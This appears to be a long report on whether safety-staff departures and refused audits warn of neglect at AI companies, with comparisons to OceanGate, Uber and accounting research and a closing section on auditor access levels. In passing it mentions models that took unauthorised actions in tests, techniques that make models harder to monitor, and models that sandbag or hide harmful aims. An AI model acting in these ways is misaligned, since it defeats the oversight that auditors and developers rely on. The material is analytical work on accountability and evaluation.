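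Several senior people left OpenAI for rivals. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines.

The departure of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), is harder to classify. He left in October 2024 after more than six years and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. He also complained of limits on what he could publish. But he expected to have more influence outside the company, and OpenAI offered to support his new work. He has since become the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Rosie Campbell, who left soon after him, wrote that some of the past year's changes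 had "unsettled" her. Futurism (*I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*) couldn't establish which changes she meant.

Resignation counts leave out safety staff who move to other jobs within a company, as two leaders of OpenAI's Preparedness team did. The team assesses catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in early 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare project at the company. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI said it had consolidated governance of these risks under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

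OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not say what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He added that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

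### Protest resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't describe any decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so outsiders had no specific claim to check.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and explained why in The New York Times, as 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported. Hitzig warned that people had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that a company selling advertising around those conversations would be tempted to manipulate them. OpenAI had promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see anyone's conversations. The resignation is evidence about how OpenAI balances its users' interests against revenue, but much weaker evidence about whether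 the company tests properly for cyberattack or biological weapons risks.

Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, and some coverage grouped them with Sharma and Hitzig. Neither raised a safety objection in his farewell post.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was more informative, partly because two people who still worked there backed some of what he had written. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger of extinction. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) do what people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks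 companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the danger is unsolved and that Anthropic's staff believe it is real, but they did not endorse Coxon's charge that the company acts irresponsibly. Their posts count slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to suppress bad news would not want its team leaders to publish it. Coxon had worked on training models rather than on safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was better placed to describe the race between AI companies than the quality of their safety tests.

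David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the main passages from TechCrunch.

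Robinson criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The colleagues he met may not represent the whole staff, but if OpenAI does employ people with that experience, it could easily show that.

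OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it was making its test environments more secure and expanding its work with outside evaluators. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which will strengthen suspicions that such letters are advertisements. But he had written the company's safety reports for years, so his essay reflected on his own work as well as OpenAI's.

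Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for change, the alternative that Hirschman called voice, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider it. Many others spoke up and stayed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research, according to Nolan, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI, according to three of its former researchers. Protest resignations are therefore rare even among people worried enough to sign a public letter.

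### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

| Team | Its job | What OpenAI did | What became of its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved it in May 2024 | Both resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on preparation for AGI | Disbanded it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage had resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" |
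| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Reorganised it by August 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads it |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research staff under one manager, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics argued that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product, but they cited no evidence that the merger had already weakened any test.

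Both arguments are plausible, since a team that joins a project early can change its design and a separate team can more easily say no at the end. The choice matters less if top executives can ignore either team's advice. The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI in July to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The Preparedness case shows that outsiders can struggle to establish whether a team still exists. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team up and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget apologised for its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and reported that only the team's leader had changed.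 The Next Web kept its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and added the denial. The Financial Times and OpenAI describe the new arrangement so similarly that much of the disagreement may be over the word "disbanded".

Closing a safety team is in one way a clearer signal than a resignation, because the company made the decision and it can't be explained by a researcher's personality or a better job offer. But a team's name matters less than how many people do its work, how much computing power they get and whether they can delay a release. OpenAI's announcements covered none of these.

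### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

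OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the three replied in an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied acting outside their jobs or leaking to the press. They specifically denied being behind a September article in The Information about a new technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

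Each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and nothing in writing. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had passed on its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and then opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

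OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. But Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI never published the specific violations.

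Later that month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the other organisation that OpenAI had let examine records of the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The representatives also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

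The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because both people leaking secrets and people who are careful about security use them. Both sides may be sincere. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for working with outsiders during the investigation, so the three could have followed the customs they knew while managers saw a breach. Outsiders can't judge, because the three haven't said exactly what they sent and OpenAI hasn't said exactly what they did wrong. The dismissals alone are therefore weak evidence of neglect.

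The firings do illustrate why two signals from one company may not be independent. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to narrow METR's access. If it had, outsiders might have counted the staff departures and the evaluator's reduced access as two separate warnings, even though both came from the same dispute. OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. On 12 September, Altman had promised them ongoing access similar to an employee's. Whether they get it will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either side's account of the firings.

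### Whether the departures came before trouble

Coxon and Robinson both resigned after the attack on Hugging Face, which contributed to Coxon's decision, according to NPR. Their resignations therefore gave outsiders no advance notice of the attack.

Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If this account is right, it is much stronger evidence of neglect than any of the resignations, because it concerns the fault itself and how managers responded to it. It would also mean that outsiders did not learn of the most valuable warning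 in time to use it.

OpenAI had been losing safety staff for two years before the attack, but this is weak evidence that departures warn of accidents. The company has had newsworthy exits or reorganisations so often since May 2024 that almost any accident would have followed one. Anthropic also weakens the case for treating departures as a warning. According to Nolan, its models also took unauthorised actions in the outside world during internal tests, although departing staff had until then largely refrained from criticising the company publicly.

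The evidence linking departures to weaker testing looks slightly stronger. In April 2025, after the departures of 2024, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a description OpenAI called unfair. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not advanced enough to need one. But Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report that spring, and it had seen no comparable public departures of safety staff. Competition could explain the hurry at both companies, and it could also have led people to leave OpenAI.

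A proper test would compare many companies on the size of their safety teams, how many people left and why, and their later accidents or the quality of their later tests. Kokotajlo's estimate roughly covers the first two for one company in one year. None of the articles and letters about these departures cites a study linking safety staff turnover at AI companies to accidents or weaker testing, so the argument still rests on individual cases.

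### Departures compared with safety grades

Protest resignations are not a reliable sign of neglect, because the companies with the most of them don't get the worst safety grades. Anthropic lost Sharma, Joe Benton and Coxon in 2026 and still had the highest overall grade in the July index, a C+. OpenAI, which has the longest list of protest resignations, came second with a C.

xAI got an F, and none of the well-known protest resignations came from its safety staff. The institute's reviewers gave a likely reason when they wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. An outsider who ranked the three companies by protest resignations would have put xAI first for safety, while the reviewers put it last.

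The comparison is limited because the grades predate Coxon's and Robinson's resignations and the October dismissals. Publishing also raises a company's grade, and a company with a large safety team publishes more. A large safety team could therefore lead to both a better grade and more public departures, even if the company's conduct were no better.

Among companies with large safety teams, the theory that resignations are a warning sign fits a little better. OpenAI has had more protest resignations than Anthropic and has a lower grade. But a gap of 0.38 points between two companies is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody can tell which company loses a larger share of its safety staff without knowing the size of both teams. An outsider who reads about a resignation should first find out how many safety researchers the company employs, because having almost none is a worse sign than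 the resignation.

### Which departures the public hears about

Contracts have also affected what former staff say publicly. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that never expired and forbade them to mention its existence. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It also released most former employees from the agreement.

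As many unhappy staff may have left OpenAI before May 2024 as after it, with fewer of them free to speak because of these terms. Some of the apparent surge that year could therefore reflect looser contracts. The terms also made the few who did speak more believable, because they were risking a lot of money.

Share ownership can keep former staff quiet even when no contract clause requires it. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it after they leave. A stock market listing weakens that incentive, because anyone can sell on the exchange once the restrictions on insiders end. But it also gives staff a reason to wait until then before they resign. Anthropic's staff could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. More departures are therefore likely when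 they can sell the rest, and the timing wouldn't be good evidence about the company's safety.

Whistleblower law affects both who speaks and to whom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting danger. The protection has four main limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on training models, probably would not.
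- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect an essay in a magazine or a message to an outside evaluator.
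- It leaves the employee to bring a case. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless.

The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring used a protected channel, though they would still have had to show that the danger was grave enough. Korbak and Balesni are in a weaker position if OpenAI dismissed them for talking to METR or Redwood Research. They could invoke the act more easily by showing that the real reason for their dismissal was a warning they had given inside the company.

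Larger developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and must send monthly updates to whoever made the report. If this works, some people who would have resigned in protest will complain internally and stay. A drop in resignations will therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that a company has become better at listening or that it has frightened its staff, as Korbak and colleagues believe OpenAI has done.

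Safety staff departures from smaller startups are even harder to track, because few reporters cover these companies and their former staff rarely have an audience. Some departures become public only through a court case, such as the lawsuit that a dismissed head of product safety filed against the robot maker Figure AI.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports that employees make under SB 53. The summaries should give a first idea of how many warnings there are for each resignation that makes the news, though they won't reveal which company a warning concerned.

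## Whether departures and refused inspections preceded harm in other industries

AI companies have had few serious accidents, so their record can't show whether departures and refused audits come before harm. Other industries have longer records. At two startups, OceanGate and Uber, employees warned managers about safety before people died. Researchers in accounting and finance have tested similar signals in large samples of listed companies.

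### OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a hull made largely of carbon fibre. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

The warnings had begun more than five years earlier, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). In January 2018 the director of marine operations, whom the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* identifies as David Lochridge, submitted an inspection report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He advised against using Titan in any trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. Rush and other managers argued with him for two hours the next day, and the company dismissed him four days after that. Other people raised concerns after he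 left:

| When | Warning | OceanGate's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter warning that its "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe | Rush received a draft and phoned to complain |
| April 2019 | A submersible owner on a test dive heard noises like gunshots from the hull and suspected a defect | Planned up to five more dives |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic | Ran more tests, then dismissed him in July |
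| 2022 | A contractor raised concerns about navigation and a loud bang that passengers had heard | Sent her home before her contract ended |
| Early 2023 | A later director of engineering left because safety was "being compromised way too much" | Left the post vacant |

Lochridge was right to distrust Titan's first hull, which he had inspected. A pilot found a large crack in it in May 2019, and OceanGate later scrapped it. He did not predict the fault that killed the five people, because the hull that imploded was a replacement. But he was also right to distrust the company's approach to testing. The replacement made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried customers to a wreck about 3,800 metres down.

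OceanGate also avoided outside inspection. Submersible operators can hire a classification society, a body that checks a vessel's design and construction against published rules. OceanGate used one for its first submersible but not for Titan. In 2019 it asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas, then dropped the idea after learning that the country required such a check. The U.S. Coast Guard says established deep-sea protocols helped give commercial submersibles a strong safety record. Other operators followed those protocols, so OceanGate's refusal should have stood out.

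Rush's reasons don't fit the unravelling argument well, because that argument is about companies hiding results they know are bad. Rush complained that classification societies held back innovation. He had ignored data that should have alarmed him, but he dived in the hull himself, so he probably did not expect to die. A refusal can be a warning even when managers believe they have nothing to hide, because an overconfident company is especially likely to have missed something that an inspector would find.

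Outsiders had little chance to connect these events. Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll. When OceanGate cancelled its 2019 expedition, it told customers that the support ship's operator had withdrawn, but it did not mention the crack.

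Titan's lack of certification was easier to see. A Canadian fisheries official who observed an expedition in July 2021 raised concerns that no regulatory body had certified the submersible, according to CP24's *Canadian officials raised concerns, but OceanGate's Titan submersible didn't see proper oversight* (2026). But Transport Canada, which is responsible for marine safety, never inspected Titan. It had no process for obtaining such information from other departments, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Authorities in two countries had therefore received warnings before the accident but did not act on them.

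### Uber's self-driving unit

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers about the unit's safety problems. He urged them to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety" (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He also wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, 2018, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*). Five days after the email, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

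In his warning, Miller had criticised the "dangerous behaviour" of the backup drivers, who were supposed to take over when the software failed. According to Gizmodo, the backup driver in the fatal crash may have been watching a television show.

The public learned of the email only in December, when the news outlet The Information published it. Miller had left Uber for another job in March. An outsider following staff departures before the crash could have learned, at most, that a manager had changed employers, which is weak evidence of a safety problem. The useful information was inside the company, as it reportedly was at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

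### Why disasters exaggerate the value of warnings

The OceanGate and Uber cases are well known because people died. Cases chosen for that reason can show how a company ignored a warning, but not how often a disaster follows one, because they leave out companies where staff raised an alarm and no disaster followed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies doing dangerous work, 10 have a disaster. Investigators find that staff had warned managers at 9 of those 10, but staff may also have warned managers at 300 of the other 990. A company with a warning would then have a 2.9% chance of disaster (9 out of 309), compared with 1% for all 1,000 companies and about 0.14% for those without a warning. The warning would be useful, with a likelihood ratio of about three, but about 97 of every 100 companies that received one would have avoided disaster.

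Investigators also search much harder after a disaster. The Coast Guard's board heard 26 witnesses over nine days and obtained a recording of Rush's argument with Lochridge. Nobody searches the files of a submersible company that has had no deaths, so any similar arguments there usually stay private. To avoid this problem, a study has to first identify companies with and without the warning sign, then follow both groups to see what happens.

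### Directors who leave unexpectedly

The closest statistical evidence on departures concerns independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't otherwise work for it. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) found that after such directors left unexpectedly, listed companies had worse share prices and operating results. These companies were also more likely to be sued by shareholders, suffer an extreme fall in their share price, and restate their earnings, which means correcting published accounts.

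A company might get into trouble because it lost a good director, or a director might leave because they see trouble coming. To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared departures with deaths, which also deprive a company of a director but are not a response to events there. The comparison indicated that directors had left because they anticipated trouble, and that their absence had not caused it.

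This supports the idea that insiders' departures can inform outsiders. A director usually gives up little by leaving, since the position is part-time, but may lose a good reputation by staying until a scandal breaks. Safety staff may have some of the same motive for leaving.

Investors seem to recognize these departures as a warning, because share prices fell on average when companies announced them. But the study counted only surprise exits, which excludes much of the ordinary turnover that makes departures from AI companies hard to interpret. The harms it measured were also mainly financial, and a director who can tell that the accounts are wrong may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous.

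### Companies where staff complain more

Evidence suggests that more internal complaints are a sign of a better company, whereas more departures suggest a worse one. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. It compared companies by how actively they used their reporting systems, based on measures such as the number of reports and how much information they contained.

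Companies with more active systems had fewer legal problems afterwards. The table gives the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one at the 84th percentile if use follows a bell curve. The figures come from NAVEX Global's (2018) account of the research, for which it supplied the data.

| Period | Material lawsuits | Total legal settlements |
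|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compares a company with many internal reports to a family in which a teenager brings problems to the dinner table. More reports can mean that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them, not necessarily that the company has more problems.

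The differences in lawsuits are small, and the study does not prove that the complaints caused them, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. NAVEX also sells whistleblowing systems, so it benefits from the conclusion. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a large number of complaints alone as bad news. This will matter when California publishes its first yearly summary of employee reports under SB 53. A rise in reports could mean that AI companies have become more dangerous or that their staff are more willing to speak.

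OceanGate's staff and contractors raised many concerns, and managers fired several of the people who raised them. The managers' response was more informative about the company than the number of concerns.

### Auditors that inspectors could not reach

Accounting also offers evidence on refused inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign ones. For years it could not inspect many of the audit firms in China, Hong Kong, Switzerland and parts of the European Union. In August 2009 it published the names of foreign audit firms it had not inspected.

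Carcello, Carver and Neal (2011), in *Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections*, studied the share prices of those auditors' clients around this and later announcements. They found a significant fall after the first list of names. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* also found that the shares of American multinationals responded to news about inspectors' access between 2010 and 2018. Investors evidently valued inspection, but lower share prices reflect their fears, which could have been mistaken.

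Accounting errors that surface later are better evidence. A study summarised in *Research Magazine 2020* (2020) found that American multinationals with more of their business in countries that blocked the inspectors were more likely to restate their accounts, which suggests that their original audits were worse.

The higher rate of errors suggests that audits are worse when nobody checks the auditors, which supports letting inspectors in. It doesn't show that companies refuse inspections because they have bad results to hide, since governments had blocked the PCAOB and a company could have an uninspected auditor without having refused anything. Multinationals with operations in these countries may also have been harder to audit in the first place.

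Similarly, when an AI company accepts an outside evaluator, customers see that someone tested the model but rarely learn whether anyone checked the evaluator's work.

### How people respond to silence

According to the unravelling argument, people will assume the worst about anything a company withholds. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or keep quiet. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

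If everyone followed the logic, only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders predicted receivers' responses fairly accurately, so those with low numbers could see that they would benefit from withholding them.

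In the experiment, receivers trusted silent senders too much mainly when they did not get repeated feedback on what those senders had been hiding. People who judge AI companies are in a similar position, because they almost never learn what a refused audit would have found. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that AI companies avoid independent checks partly because hardly anyone holds it against them.

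Publishing grades for everyone might solve the problem, and restaurants have long been the standard example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Posting was mandatory in some of the county's cities and optional in others. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

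The finding on illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that California's largest salmonella outbreak hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Illness then fell by a similar amount in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may have improved scores without making food much safer. AI companies would probably try to raise their grades too, so a grading scheme for them would need a separate check on whether accidents become rarer.

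### What applies to AI companies

The experiment on silence probably carries over best, because it is more about how people interpret silence than about any particular industry. If anything, its task of guessing a number from 1 to 5 is much easier than judging what a refusal implies about an AI model. The study of directors gives outsiders some reason to take unexpected departures seriously when the person leaving had access to confidential information, but much less when a competitor could have offered that person a far better job.

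The statistical methods work poorly for AI because there are so few leading companies. Stubben and Welch studied more than 1,000 companies, while the AI Safety Index grades nine. Suppose three of the nine had protest resignations and three later had serious accidents. Even if the two were unrelated, at least two of the three companies with resignations would also have accidents 23% of the time by chance.

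Accountants and submersible builders also have agreed standards, which AI developers lack. Accounting rules help establish that published figures were wrong, and a classification society can check a hull against its own published requirements. Without such standards, two researchers studying the same AI companies could disagree about which had refused an audit or which had neglected safety.

Harm may also occur too late for a study to count it. More than five years passed between Lochridge's dismissal and the loss of Titan. A researcher who checked after three years would probably have recorded his warning as a false alarm, because OceanGate kept the crack in the first hull secret. AI companies replace their models far more often than OceanGate replaced its hull, so a warning about one model could come true in a later one, after most people have forgotten who gave it.

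## What an audit can find with access to model weights

How much a company hides by refusing an audit depends on what the auditor asked to see. An auditor who can only chat with a finished model learns roughly what a determined customer could. Examining the weights may reveal abilities and behaviors that no conversation would, and reading the company's records may reveal what managers knew about them. Researchers have tested how much this deeper access helps by deliberately hiding flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. In some of these tests, access to the weights helped less than one might expect.

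### From a chat window to the company's files

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, they described "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data and internal documents. Apollo Research's short notice of the work, published under the same title (2024), adds that a model's answers only show how it behaves, while looking inside it can help explain why. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues developed these distinctions into a detailed taxonomy in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest.

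| What the auditor gets | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The public interface | What can an ordinary user get the product to do? |
| The model without its safeguards | What could someone do who got past the filters and refusals? |
| The model's visible reasoning | Did the model fail a task because it couldn't do it, or did it hold back? |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have abilities that questions alone don't bring out? |
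| Internal activity and weights | Is the model registering something that its answers leave out? |
| Earlier checkpoints and training data | When did a bad habit appear, and what caused it? |
| Company records and staff | Who noticed the problem, and what did they do about it? |

When auditors test a model through its public interface, filters can hide what the underlying model can do, query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics, and the model is already on sale. Auditors therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version refuses a question about a pathogen, auditors can't tell whether it could have answered. The helpful-only version usually attempts an answer, which gives them a better idea of what a thief or a skilled manipulator could get out of the model.

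Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who can read the raw text can often see whether a model misunderstood a task or deliberately did it badly. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the auditor only reads what the model writes.

Fine-tuning is a short burst of extra training on new examples. It lets an auditor test what the model could do after someone had adapted it, which matters if customers can adapt it themselves or thieves might. The taxonomy calls this grey-box access, along with seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Those probabilities can save an auditor many attempts. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten words long, and the model gives each word in turn a 40% chance. The whole answer then has a chance of 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10,000. An auditor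 who could only ask the question repeatedly would need nearly 29,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate the answer's chance in a single pass, but only for answers they think to check.

White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. That has begun to change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to let the company Goodfire analyse its models' internals.

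Auditors can use earlier checkpoints and training data to trace how a model developed. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, worries that a model could pick up a harmful aim during training and then learn to conceal it. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the aim may be easier to spot halfway through training than at the end. The training data can then help auditors find the cause, which is fairly easy to fix if it is one faulty dataset but harder if it is a slight pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks.

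Even the complete training data would leave out the company's decisions. For example, engineers who notice alarming reasoning in a half-trained model might add examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but enough of them may teach the model to sound safe without making it safe. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to log what they saw during training and how they reacted. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors see how the company divides its computing power, read governance records and interview staff.

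### Grading the access and grading the conclusion

Charnock and colleagues group the kinds of access an auditor could have into three levels. The lowest, AL1, includes the helpful-only model, its raw reasoning and basic information about its training and safeguards. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. AL3 adds full access to the model's internals, a breakdown of its training data and the company's complete internal test reports. They think leading companies could already provide AL2 without serious security risks.

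The levels also specify how much time evaluators should get. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, which the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 calls for longer. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a company could grant deep access and still reveal very little by setting a short deadline.

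Brundage and colleagues grade something different, which is how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the organisation. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
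- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, and isn't feasible yet either.

An audit can't reach the top of this scale through access to weights alone, because a company could deceive its auditor by supplying the weights of a safer model than the one it uses.

### Methods that need the weights

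One family of methods reads a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a simple detector, known as a linear probe, researchers record the activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, and then look for multipliers that separate the two. For new text, the probe calculates

*score* = *m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*a*ₙ,

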